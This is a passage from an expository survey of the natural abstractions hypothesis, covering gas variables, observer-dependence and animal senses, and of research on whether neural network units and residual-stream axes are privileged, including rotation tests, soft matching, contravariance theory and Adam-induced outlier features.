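Now suppose the two samples share one cylinder, separated by a sliding, insulating wall. If the pressure is higher on the left, the wall moves right, compressing one gas and expanding the other until the pressures match. After that, measuring the pressure of either gas gives the pressure of both, but their temperatures can still differ. The natural latent across the wall depends on the kind of wall, and for this one it is pressure alone. Within each gas, the natural latent is still pressure and temperature together.

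| Wall between the gases | What they share once they settle |
|---|---|
| Fixed and insulating | nothing |
| Sliding and insulating | pressure |
| Fixed and heat-conducting | temperature |
| Sliding and heat-conducting | pressure and temperature |

Within a single gas, we had no reason to prefer one pair of variables to another. The wall gives us a reason, just as the neighbouring gear gave us a reason to use speed as a variable for a gear.

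What the observer already knows can still matter. Suppose an observer knows the mass of each gas, m₁ and m₂, and the total volume V. From the pressure p and the left-hand temperature T₁, this observer can calculate the left-hand volume, V₁ = m₁RT₁/p, and then the right-hand temperature, T₂ = p(V − V₁)/(m₂R). The two gases are therefore no longer independent given the pressure alone, and for this observer the natural latent across the sliding wall is pressure and temperature together. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that background information can make this kind of difference.

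### Other aims and other sensors

*Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) suggests that pressure is a useful abstraction because people care about large-scale patterns. It would not be useful to someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule.

Wentworth answered that pressure would be natural even then. The molecule's later position is part of the later state of the gas, and pressure, temperature and volume summarise nearly everything we can learn about that state from ordinary measurements. Chaos destroys the rest of the information, because each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's direction by roughly a hundred or more. Ten collisions, which take one or two billionths of a second in ordinary air, therefore multiply it by at least about 10²⁰.

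Soto objected that knowing the pressure does not help to locate the molecule, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the container. Wentworth had already allowed for a similar case, in which someone wants only a fine detail of the position that nobody could predict, so an empty summary is good enough. But he denied that observers can choose freely which macrostates to track, because their sensors determine what they can distinguish, and after that they can only discard information.

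Soto concluded that an observer with different sensors could have different natural abstractions, and that the observer's aims might also matter if we define a summary by the particular variable it helps to predict. Wentworth agreed. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes two agents that make the same predictions about the same observations.

Soto then asked whether an AI system with a goal about molecular patterns might form abstractions that people could not understand. Wentworth replied that general intelligence is useful for some goals. In a game whose winning conditions become clear only late, for example, players benefit from gathering resources and information early. An agent in that position learns many widely useful abstractions and can pick up others when it needs them. Soto added that people have built thermal cameras, so observers who start with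 different senses may end up tracking similar things. He found this plausible but wanted quantitative arguments for it.

One commenter thought that this reply confused forming an abstraction from one's own observations with understanding an abstraction that another agent uses. The other agent's abstraction may depend on many simpler ones that the observer has never had a reason to learn. The gas example does not show this difficulty because there are no useful levels of abstraction between the molecules and the whole gas.

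Another commenter proposed that natural abstractions are the ones with the most reach, which let us predict or change a surprising amount. Soto answered that for any way of dividing up the possible states, we can construct just as many other divisions that it affects. The ugly duckling theorem raises the same difficulty, since "a surprising amount" has no meaning until we decide which effects count for more.

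### What the observer contributes

Shalizi and Moore offer a more exact account of what comes from the observer and what comes from the world. The observer starts with whatever quantities they can measure and are interested in. Two histories of measurements belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future measurements:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2)

Apart from cases with zero probability, this grouping of histories is the only one that keeps all the information about the future and makes as few distinctions as possible. The choice of measurements is subjective, but once it is made, the system's dynamics determine the states.

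For example, suppose someone records only the position of a frictionless swing. At the lowest point, the swing could be moving left or right, and the previous measurement shows which. The recorded histories therefore fall into states that specify both position and velocity. Someone who recorded only velocity would arrive at the same states, because changes in velocity reveal the position, but someone who recorded only the swing's colour would not. Different sensors can therefore lead to the same summary, as long as their measurements depend on the same underlying motion.

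### The conditions for convergence

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues more generally that a failure to share abstractions would count against the hypothesis only if the systems had similar senses and similar surroundings. The two cameras from the first section show why the senses must be similar. The surroundings matter too, since someone on North Sentinel Island who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one.

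They must also face similar constraints. In the pixel game from the first section, a program with unlimited memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares, without using categories. Categories such as "top half" and "bottom half" become useful only if something penalises long programs. Finally, they must have similar goals. Honeybees have an abstraction for the dance that tells other bees where to find flowers. People can learn it only if they set out to study bees, and it took researchers years.

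The essay argues that if the hypothesis requires all four similarities, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions. If it does not require all four, its defenders should name an abstraction that persists when all four change. The essay contends that whatever abstraction they name, one could design a system that lacks it.

One reply is that a system can do without natural abstractions, but only inefficiently. Separate instructions are manageable for 36 squares, but a screen of a million pixels would need a million of them, while the rule about the top half would stay the same length. A system can also save effort with an abstraction that does not fit the world, but then it makes mistakes. On this view, reasoning that is both efficient and correct has to use natural abstractions. This answers the point about memory better than the point about goals,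 because "rim" and "middle" are also efficient and correct for the agent that needs them.

Another commenter imagined both agents playing on the same board, where each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves. This gives agents a reason to converge on similar categories, but only when their actions affect each other.

Another reply is that some deafblind people have learned to understand speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face. They acquired the same abstractions as other people through a different sense. But they had human brains and human teachers, so their success is weak evidence about minds that have neither.

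### Evidence from animals

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue from biology that the differences between observers are real and useful. An animal's *Umwelt* is the world as it can sense, understand and act on it. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, and ultraviolet patterns on flowers matter to them. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while humans have three types of cone. Bosch and colleagues say these differences are systematic and suit each species' way of life, whereas if all capable systems approached a single best representation of the world, any remaining differences should be random errors.

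They expect partial agreement where the demands on different systems overlap. For instance, sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. Because of this redundancy across senses, an obstacle is a good candidate for an abstraction that animals with very different bodies would share.

Bosch and colleagues disagree with Wentworth mainly about what greater ability would change. They doubt that a bee with a larger brain and more data would develop human representations, while Wentworth expects differences in sensors to matter less as ability grows. Comparing existing species cannot settle this, because only humans routinely build instruments to detect what their senses miss.

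### Scales and instruments

Some critics argue that even the standard gas variables involve choices that physics does not determine. For example, the entropy of a macrostate measures how many detailed states are compatible with it. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so to get a finite number we must divide them into cells, and classical mechanics does not fix the cell size. But this choice is fairly harmless, because if the number of molecules is fixed and the cells are small, halving the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy of every macrostate and leaves entropy differences unchanged.

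Choosing which quantities define the macrostates matters more. Shalizi and Moore reject the view that entropy is purely subjective, because it would imply that an ice cube melts when an observer becomes ignorant enough about it. But macrostates are not purely objective either, since that would require a single level of description, and more than one works well. Thermodynamics describes a gas by averages over the whole of it, while fluid dynamics describes how its density varies from place to place. We can generally calculate the averages from the finer description but not the other way round, so choosing between them means choosing how much detail to keep.

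Abstractions also hold only under certain conditions. If we cool a gas until it becomes solid, temperature and pressure are no longer enough to summarize what we can learn about the rest from one part, because we can now also infer the position and orientation of the rest from any piece. This change happens in the material, so it does not make the abstraction depend on the observer. Critics add that no single microscopic property corresponds to temperature, since both light and a gas of molecules can have one. However, light and molecules exchange heat until their temperatures are equal, so we can identify temperature as the quantity that becomes equal, as with the heat-conducting wall.

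A stronger objection is that one theory does not always turn smoothly into another as the scale changes. For example, light reflecting off the inside of a coffee cup forms a bright curve on the coffee's surface. A theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness along this curve. A theory that treats light as waves predicts a pattern of fringes and a finite brightness, however short the wavelength. Someone who knew only the ray theory could not discover the fringes by making it more precise. Two learners who studied light at different scales might therefore have concepts that do not translate neatly. But this is no reason to expect learners who work at the same scale to disagree.

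For neural networks, the origin of the data is a more immediate problem. Cameras mostly record the wavelengths that people can see, and people decide what to photograph and write about. An image model and a language model may both form the concept "car" because both learned from the ways people depict and discuss cars. Satellite images and medical scans add variety, but people also designed the instruments that produce them. Agreement between such models is therefore weak evidence about systems that learn from other sources. A model trained only on simulations of quantum systems would be a better test.

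### Which arguments concern the basis

Very few of these arguments are about the choice of basis. The pairs of gas variables are recodings of one another. But a bee and a human looking at the same flower measure different variables, as do a pressure gauge and a device that tracks single molecules, so their observations are not recodings of one another. The agents in the pixel game differ only in purpose.

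One reply to *Abstractions are not Natural* concerns coordinates. The commenter says that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre is not, since other cultures have measured in yards and cubits.

### A limited set of abstractions

Wentworth responds to dependence on the observer by proposing a weaker form of convergence, in which an observer's senses and aims affect which natural abstractions it uses but not which ones are available. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface may have no concept of a tree. But Wentworth expects the set of available abstractions to be approximately discrete, so that none is almost the same as "tree" but slightly different.

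For the two joined gases, the four walls in the table allow four shared summaries. No wall makes, say, pressure multiplied by the square root of temperature the only thing the gases share. Different observers may be interested in different walls, but they choose from the same list. This also weakens the challenge in *Abstractions are not Natural*, because for every abstraction there could be a system that lacks it even if all systems draw on a common set.

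One critic of the idea that concepts are discrete compared them to a palette of 100 colours, chosen to reproduce a picture of a dog as accurately as possible. The best palette changes slightly if we measure errors in a different colour space, use another algorithm or photograph the dog from another angle. Concepts might likewise vary continuously with an observer's senses and values. Wentworth replied with a set of points that form six clusters. Different algorithms will place the clusters slightly differently but still find six. Algorithms that use only horizontal position will find three, and those that use only height will find two, but there is no continuous range of groupings in between.

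His reply works when there are gaps between the clusters, because a boundary can then move a little without any point changing sides. The colours in a photograph may have few such gaps. In the round colour space of the second section, infinitely many divisions were equally good, so the set of good divisions is not always discrete. In Wentworth's own example, the choice of axis also determines whether we find two groups or three. And a discrete set may still be very large, as with the million or more subgroups of 20 dogs.

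The weaker claim predicts that if two observers both have a natural concept close to "tree", the two concepts will match, apart from small errors in learning them. It does not predict that both observers will have such a concept, so two systems could each use only natural abstractions and still have few in common.

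## Whether single units in image networks mean more than rotated axes

A researcher can change how a neural network encodes information by rotating the activations in one layer, whereas in people and animals it is hard to change the encoding without also changing what they sense or want.

The first experiments of this kind tested whether single units in image classifiers respond to things people can name. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated a unit usually had something in common. Images chosen the same way for random directions, which mix all the units, were just as coherent. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a method called Network Dissection. They found fewer interpretable units the further they rotated a layer.

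The two tests set different standards. Szegedy and colleagues judged a handful of images by eye and could settle on any shared property after seeing them. Images with similar representations often look alike, so the images furthest along almost any direction will probably share something. Bau and colleagues used a fixed list of concepts and a set of images whose pixels people had labelled. For each unit, they marked the parts of each image where it was most active and compared them with the labelled regions. If a unit is active over 100 pixels, a dog covers 300, and the two areas share 80, they cover 320 pixels in total and the overlap is 80/320 = 0.25. A unit counted as a detector only if its overlap with some concept across the whole set was high enough. A random direction might have dogs in all its top images but also respond fairly strongly to grass and carpets, in which case it would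 pass the first test and fail the second.

Network Dissection still depends on the list, because a unit that tracks a property nobody thought to label counts as uninterpretable.

### The rotation experiment

We don't need a list of concepts to test whether axes recur. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, and de Varda and colleagues set out the steps in detail. Let X be a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit of one network, and let Y be a similar table for another network or a brain.

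1. Draw a random rotation Q and apply a fraction α of it to X. Any rotation consists of turns within separate planes, and Qᵅ turns each plane by α times the full angle. At α = 0 the axes are the native ones, and at α = 1 they are random.
2. On a training set of inputs, match each unit of Y to the one axis of XQᵅ with which it correlates most strongly, whether positively or negatively.
3. Keep these matches, and calculate the correlation of each pair on held-out inputs. If a pair correlated negatively in training, reverse the sign.
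4. Average the results over the units of Y, then repeat for other rotations and other values of α.

The held-out inputs guard against chance matches. With 100 training inputs and 512 axes unrelated to a target unit, the best axis will typically show a correlation of about 0.3 with that unit. On new inputs, the correlations of such matches average zero.

Suppose a target unit has a correlation of 0.8 with one unit of X and none with the others, and the units of X vary independently and by equal amounts. If X has only two units, rotating by 45 degrees makes each new axis an equal mixture of the two, and the target's highest correlation with any axis drops to 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. If X has 512 units, a random rotation gives each new axis only a small share of the matching unit, and the highest correlation drops to about 0.11.

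Units in real networks correlate with one another, so the drop is usually smaller. If all the variation lies along a single direction, every axis carries the same signal after almost any rotation, and the score does not change. A small drop can therefore mean that the native axes are only slightly privileged, or that a few directions dominate the representation.

De Varda and colleagues also search for the rotation that gives the highest matching score, to see how much the native axes could be improved on. The native axes would score no better than random ones if they were arbitrary, and as well as this optimum if no other axes could do better.

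### Matching networks of different widths

When two networks have the same number of units, we can pair the units one to one and choose the pairing with the highest average correlation. When the widths differ, some units have no partner. Matching each unit to the one it correlates with most, as in step 2, gives every unit a partner, but it also makes a wide enough network seem to resemble every other network. Suppose a, b, c and d are uncorrelated units. Network X has a and b, network Y has c and d, and network Z has all four. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect match in Z, even though no unit in X correlates with any unit in Y.

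*Soft Matching Distance* avoids this by limiting how often a unit can serve as a match. Each of the Nₓ units in X has a weight of 1/Nₓ to distribute, and each of the N_y units in Y must receive a total weight of 1/N_y. If Pᵢⱼ is the weight that unit i gives to unit j, and rᵢⱼ is their correlation, the score is

s = max_P Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ.

In the example, unit a has a weight of 1/2 to give, but its twin in Z can accept only 1/4. The rest must go to a unit with which a has no correlation. The same is true of b, so X scores 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 against Z instead of 1. The corresponding distance also obeys the triangle inequality, so two networks that are both very close to a third must be close to each other. (The problem with best matches does less harm in the rotation experiment, because rotating a network does not change its width.)

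*Soft Matching Distance* applies the score to image classifiers while gradually rotating the basis. For two ResNet20 networks trained on the same small photographs from different random starts, the score was highest in the native basis and fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers. It also happened when one network had a different architecture, VGG16, or was trained on a related data set with 100 classes instead of ten. The axes therefore recur across networks more often than they would by chance, though the match is far from perfect.

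Many of the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, are edge detectors that each respond to edges at a particular angle. After a random rotation of the layer's axes, hardly any filter looks like an edge detector, but a rotation-invariant measure still gives the original and rotated filters a perfect similarity score.

### A basis that matters but is not unique

Brown and colleagues asked whether a network could learn to use rotated axes. They trained a small image network to 92% accuracy, rotated the values in its first layer just before the ReLU step, and froze that layer. They then retrained all the later layers, rotated and froze the second, and so on through the network. Retraining could not make up for the rotations. The error rose about as much as when they gave the frozen layers random weights, and it rose more for deeper layers. Rotating even a single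 layer increased the error considerably.

The rotation does damage because ReLU then sets the negative values in the rotated code to zero, and no later layer can recover them. If Brown and colleagues had also retrained the rotated layer, its weights could have undone the rotation. Their experiment therefore shows that a trained layer relies on its axes, but not that other training runs would find the same axes.

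They tested this separately by pairing the units of two networks one to one, choosing the pairs that maximised total covariance. The match stayed nearly constant as they made ResNet20 up to 32 times wider, and never approached 1. Two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones, except when the networks were very narrow.

This last result seems to conflict with *Soft Matching Distance*, but the baselines differ. *Soft Matching Distance* compares a trained network with a rotated copy of itself, while Brown and colleagues compare trained networks with random ones. Untrained units might match well because they respond to simple properties that many random filters pick up, such as overall brightness. Training could then lower the match while making the remaining agreement depend more on the native axes. Brown and colleagues did not rotate the networks in this comparison, so their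 data cannot confirm this explanation. Both studies still rule out a unique set of axes that every training run finds.

Brown and colleagues also question earlier evidence that wide networks are nearly the same apart from the order of their units. If we reorder the units of one network to match another and average their weights, the averaged network performs almost as well as the originals, at least for wide networks on simple tasks. However, even without reordering, averaging works better in wider networks, and this holds even when one of the two networks has random weights. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise better, so the success of averaging overstates how similar their units are.

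Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one network into another, froze them, and trained the rest from a new random start. The axes of the later layers then matched much better, in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Both architectures have a residual connection that carries each block's values forward, which may help later layers keep the axes of earlier ones. Some of the apparent disagreement between networks may therefore come from arbitrary differences in their first few layers.

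### Agreement with sensory cortex

Khosla and colleagues applied the rotation approach to brains as well as networks. In both vision and hearing, they found shared axes between people, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. De Varda and colleagues report that the native basis is much closer to the best possible rotation in these systems than in language models.

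The axes in a brain scan are usually voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. A match between voxels shows that groups of neighbouring neurons have similar preferences, but not that single neurons do.

The choice of measure can also change which network looks most like the brain. *Soft Matching Distance* compares four image classifiers with brain scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 pictures. When linear regression predicted the voxels from each network's units, all the networks fitted three visual pathways about equally well. Under soft matching, all four networks fitted the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than the other two pathways, and the convolutional networks fitted it better than the transformers did. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) likewise argues that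 ignoring rotations may be a mistake in brain regions selective for visual categories, because their representations consistently favour certain axes.

These regions respond to categories such as faces, places and food. Image classifiers also develop units that are selective for categories, even though they have no human needs, so the regions' axes need not reflect what matters to humans. Khosla and colleagues suggest more general advantages. They report that the privileged axes keep fewer neurons active, require less wiring to later stages, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

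Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether the axes affect performance. They trained 180 networks to sort small photographs into ten classes, and gave each an extra objective, either to match or to avoid matching the axes of one layer in a reference network. Each comparison used twenty networks. For every layer they tested, the networks that matched were more accurate, and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

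However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the axes, because the soft matching score also depends on the geometry of the representation. Networks that had to avoid a match could have done so by arranging the images differently, which could have reduced their accuracy whatever axes they used. A stricter test would hold the distances between images fixed and change only the axes.

### Why a crease cannot move

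Experiments can show that axes recur, but they do not explain why. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Contravariance Theory*. The name refers to the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve hard tasks should resemble one another.

Let zᴬ(x) and zᴮ(x) be the values in corresponding layers of networks A and B for input x, before ReLU. The networks are weakly aligned at this layer if an affine map E(z) = Tz + a turns A's values into B's,

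zᴮ(x) = E(zᴬ(x)) for every input x,

and never sends two different points to the same point. They are strongly aligned if each unit of A has its own partner in B whose value is always α times that of A's unit, for some non-zero constant α. Weak alignment permits any rotation, while strong alignment permits only reordering and rescaling the units.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment at two adjacent layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one, as long as ReLU has a real effect on the units in between. We can see why with two units. Suppose A's units have the values u and v, and B's units are the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

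p = (u + v)/√2
q = (v − u)/√2

Before ReLU, the networks are weakly aligned. Now keep v at 1 and increase u from −1 to 1.

| u | A's units after ReLU | B's units after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

No affine map can turn A's values (the middle column) into B's (the right-hand column), because A has the same values at u = −1 and u = 0, while B has different ones. An affine map can't turn B's values into A's either, because affine maps preserve midpoints, and B's middle row is halfway between its other two rows, but A's is not.

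ReLU bends the output wherever a unit's value crosses zero. As u increases, A's output bends at u = 0, while B's bends at u = −1 and u = 1. An affine map can stretch or tilt the output, but it keeps straight segments straight. If it loses no information, it also cannot flatten a bend, so each bend stays at the same input.

If the networks are also weakly aligned at the next layer, their creases must occur at the same inputs. Each unit of A whose crease is visible must therefore have a partner in B that is zero at the same inputs. If two units are affine functions of u and v and are zero along the same line, they can differ only by a constant factor. For example, u and 3u are both zero where u = 0, but u + v is zero along a different line. So B's unit must equal A's unit times a constant α.

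Yamins and Nayebi call a unit "used" if inputs fall on both sides of its zero line and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. If all the inputs fall on one side, ReLU leaves no crease. For example, if u, v, p and q were positive for every input, ReLU would change nothing, and A and B would stay weakly aligned despite having different axes. If the next layer gives the unit zero weight, the crease exists but doesn't affect that layer.

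The same argument works for softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of ReLU, except that the creases become gradual curves and α must be 1.

### How many units must match

The theorem covers only used units, so it matters how many of them a task requires. Let d be the number of units in A's layer. Let m be the smallest number of used units in that layer with which any network of the same general architecture could reach a given level of performance. If A reaches this level and the two weak alignments hold exactly, then

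share of A's units with a partner in B ≥ m/d.

If a task requires 300 of a layer's 512 units, at least 59% of the layer's units are guaranteed to have a partner, compared with only about 10% if the task requires 50. Yamins and Nayebi therefore treat m, the number of units required, as a measure of how hard the task is for that layer.

Real networks are never exactly weakly aligned. A second theorem covers sequences of network pairs whose weights stay within fixed limits and whose affine mismatch at both layers shrinks towards zero. In such a sequence, the share of units that match to any chosen accuracy short of perfection eventually reaches m/d. For a particular pair, the bound is m/d minus a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch. This penalty depends on constants that Yamins and Nayebi do not calculate, so the theory does not yet predict how well two ResNets, for example, should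 match.

Two networks whose axes match perfectly could still group objects differently. Yamins and Nayebi point out that one network may contain more copies of a unit than another. Copies add no new axis, but they give the existing one more weight in the distances between objects. Four copies of the fruit network's redness unit have the same effect as doubling its redness axis, which moved the apple from the melon's group to the cherry's.

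### How agreement spreads to earlier layers

The theorems so far assume weak alignment at two adjacent layers. Yamins and Nayebi next ask why separately trained networks would be weakly aligned. They start from a pattern they call zippering, which Thobani and co-workers observed in AlexNet-like networks trained from different random starts. At each layer, a linear map predicted one network's values from another's quite well before the nonlinearity but much less well after it. The prediction improved again once the next layer's weights were applied.

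They think each layer's units carry some variation specific to one training run, which the next layer's weights discard while keeping what the task needs. But the pattern also shows that the units match only partly. If every unit had a partner that differed only by a positive factor, ReLU would preserve the match, and agreement would not fall.

The zippering theorem applies to networks in which every layer is minimal, meaning roughly that no unit's function is redundant given the others. If two such networks are weakly aligned at a final layer, they are strongly aligned at all the earlier layers the theorem covers, apart from exceptional choices of weights. The proof works backwards. Because the networks agree at a given layer, we can write that layer's values in two ways, as a weighted sum of A's units after the nonlinearity and as a weighted sum of B's:

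b + Σⱼ vⱼ φ(gⱼ(x)) = b′ + Σᵢ v′ᵢ φ(g′ᵢ(x)).

Here φ is the nonlinearity, gⱼ and g′ᵢ are the functions the units compute before applying it, v and v′ are the outgoing weights, and b and b′ are constants. For minimal networks, the two sums must generally contain the same functions, just as a ReLU network's behaviour generically identifies its units. The previous layers therefore match unit by unit, and the same argument applies one layer further back.

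The approximate version is much more fragile. If e is the affine mismatch at the final layer, the share of units that match to accuracy θ is at least

1 − e² ∏ L² / ((1 − θ)² d),

where L is a constant for each layer that limits how much the mismatch can grow on the way back. Suppose L is 3 at each of four layers, d is 512, and we require an accuracy of 0.9. The product is then 3⁸ = 6,561, and the bound guarantees nothing unless e is below about 0.028. With more layers or larger constants, the limit on e would be stricter still.

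Yamins and Nayebi conclude that good performance on a hard task is enough to force networks' axes to match. But their proof works backward from the final layer, where it assumes that the networks' representations match up to an affine transformation, and equal performance does not ensure this. The proof therefore does not apply to Nielsen and colleagues' two image networks, which performed almost equally well but had representations that were far from being linear transformations of each other.

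### Whether trained networks meet the assumptions

Yamins and Nayebi guess that m/d is often moderate or high, even though modern networks seem to have far more weights than they need. They argue that excess weights don't imply a small m/d, because m counts units rather than weights. A layer that connects 512 units to another 512 has 262,144 weights, and many different settings of these weights could give the same result while still using every unit. They also argue that the layers of image classifiers are fairly narrow for the variety of images they must sort, and that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that they use the extra units.

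This reply shows that m/d need not be small, but not how large it is. Extra units can improve a network on average without each of them being necessary. Because m is a minimum over all networks with the same architecture, any successful pruning gives an upper bound on m. If someone can cut a layer from 512 units to 100 without making the loss worse, then m is at most 100, and the theorem guarantees matches for at most 20% of the original layer. To estimate m, Yamins and Nayebi propose pruning units, disabling them one by one, or retraining narrower networks.

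Width makes the guarantee harder to interpret. At a fixed level of performance, widening a layer increases d but not m, so the guaranteed share falls. But a wider network may also perform better, and a stricter performance standard can raise m. The theory gives only a lower bound, so the nearly constant match that Brown and colleagues found does not contradict it. However, that result is not evidence that wider networks come closer to sharing all their axes.

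Some evidence suggests that harder tasks make networks more alike. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and co-workers on recurrent networks, which process their inputs step by step. On harder tasks, networks trained from different starting points developed more similar dynamics, even though their weights became more different. This fits the theory's general claim, but networks can have similar dynamics without having matching units.

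The theorem also does not cover certain exceptional weights, and training might still lead to them, as with the identifiability theorems. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it should, but they leave the question open.

The theory derives the shared axes from a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately. So even if all these assumptions hold, matching axes reflect how engineers build networks as well as how the world is structured. The theory also gives no reason to expect the shared axes to correspond to human concepts.

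Yamins and Nayebi expect matching structure in the feed-forward and attention parts of a transformer, but not along the axes of its residual stream, because no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately there. They suggest this is why Kapoor and co-workers did not find privileged axes in vision transformers. But De Varda and colleagues find a small preference for the native axes in the residual streams of language models, which the theory does not predict.

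## Whether the axes of language models are arbitrary

In a transformer, no nonlinearity acts directly on the coordinates of the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix of weights and adds its result back through another, and the nonlinearity acts only on values inside the layer. If x is the stream, φ the nonlinearity, and W_in and W_out the two matrices, a feed-forward layer computes

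x → x + W_out φ(W_in x).

Now rotate the stream by an orthogonal matrix Q, and replace W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. The layer then computes

Qx → Qx + QW_out φ(W_inQᵀQx) = Q(x + W_out φ(W_in x)).

The values inside φ do not change, and the new stream is the old one rotated. If we adjust every layer this way, along with the matrices that turn words into vectors and vectors into predictions, the model's output stays the same for every input. The architecture therefore gives little reason for any axis of the stream to matter. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, if a feature points in a random direction, each of its coordinates is typically about 1/√1280, or 3%, of its length.

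### Outlier coordinates

In real transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out from the rest. Tim Dettmers found that in large models a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. All three had worked on the 2022 paper that described the stream as having no privileged basis. In a model with 200 million parameters, they found such outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer.

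Kurtosis measures outliers without requiring a threshold for what counts as one. After the mean is subtracted from each coordinate, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average second power. If 99 coordinates are 1 or −1 and one is 20, the kurtosis is about 64, taking the mean as zero. After a random rotation, the coordinates of any vector look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A value well above 3 therefore shows that the axes are special, although a value of 3 does not prove that they are arbitrary. The model's kurtosis was far above 3 in the native basis and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

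One possible cause of the outliers was the normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each layer. The standard version subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, so it depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that works the same way in any rotated basis, and the outliers remained.

Another possible cause was rounding, since computers store numbers with limited precision. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, but rounding might still have mattered during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every layer undid the same rotation when it read the stream and applied it again when it wrote. With a rotation-invariant normalisation step, this model is the original with its stream written in other coordinates, so only rounding could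 make it train differently from the original. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared a set of axes.

Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was about 3. The outliers reappeared in the model with one shared rotation, in the coordinates in which the layers computed, but only slight traces appeared in the model with independent rotations. The outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers compute in the same axes, and they are not necessary for good predictions. After ruling out other explanations, Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the weights.

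### Why Adam depends on the axes

Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Adam also divides the step for each weight by a measure of how large that weight's recent gradients have been:

step = −η m / (√v + ε),

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of its square, η sets the overall step size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the first step, after the usual correction for starting the averages at zero, m/√v is simply the sign of the gradient.

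Adam can take a different step when the same problem is written in rotated coordinates, while gradient descent takes the same step. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 4. Gradient descent moves them in the ratio 3 to 4, while Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the gradient is (5, 0), gradient descent still takes the same step, but Adam moves only along the new first axis, which in the old coordinates is a step in the ratio 3 to 4.

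*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out that if two transformers differ only by a rotation of the residual stream and are trained on the same data in the same order, they will give the same outputs at every step under gradient descent but not under Adam. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, ran a test of this kind on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. A rotation inside each head left the starting model's predictions unchanged, but Adam made the rotated and unrotated copies diverge at the first step. By the end of training, the matrices that determine where the heads attend were 56% apart. A version of Adam with a single step size for all weights kept the copies together, so the difference comes from scaling each weight separately rather than from adapting the step size as such.

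These results show that Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes, but not that Adam causes the outliers. Two researchers tested whether it does in 2024 by training a transformer with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent plus momentum (which averages recent gradients but does not rescale them weight by weight). The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the comparison was practical only because the model was so small.

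Larger experiments suggest that Adam is not the only cause. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) used a related measure that equals 1 when every coordinate is equally active. A standard transformer with 125 million parameters scored 61.4 when trained with Adam. Replacing Adam with SOAP, which runs Adam in a rotated set of axes, lowered the score to 5.1. Keeping Adam but removing the normalisation layers, with other changes to keep training stable, lowered it to 12.0, and making both changes lowered it to 1.2. He, Noci and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from combining normalisation with an optimiser that treats each weight separately. Removing only the learned scales from the normalisation layers did not prevent the outliers, which agrees with Elhage and colleagues' result.

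Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, found the same at a larger scale. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The excess kurtosis was about 1,819 with Adam, and still 361 when they trained every layer with Muon, an optimiser that does not rescale individual weights. It fell to 0.04 only when they also gave the normalisation layers a single shared scale and added matrices that spread out the word embeddings. Across ten benchmarks, the model without outliers averaged 41.4 and the Adam model 41.5.

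Adam does benefit from some axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that a transformer with 124 million parameters trains worse with Adam after a random rotation of its whole parameter space. That rotation mixes weights from unrelated parts of the network, and rotating each layer's weights separately does less harm. Elhage and colleagues' fixed rotations changed how layers exchange information, but Adam still worked on the layers' individual weights, so the axes that help Adam train need not be those of the residual stream.

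### Whether the axes recur across models

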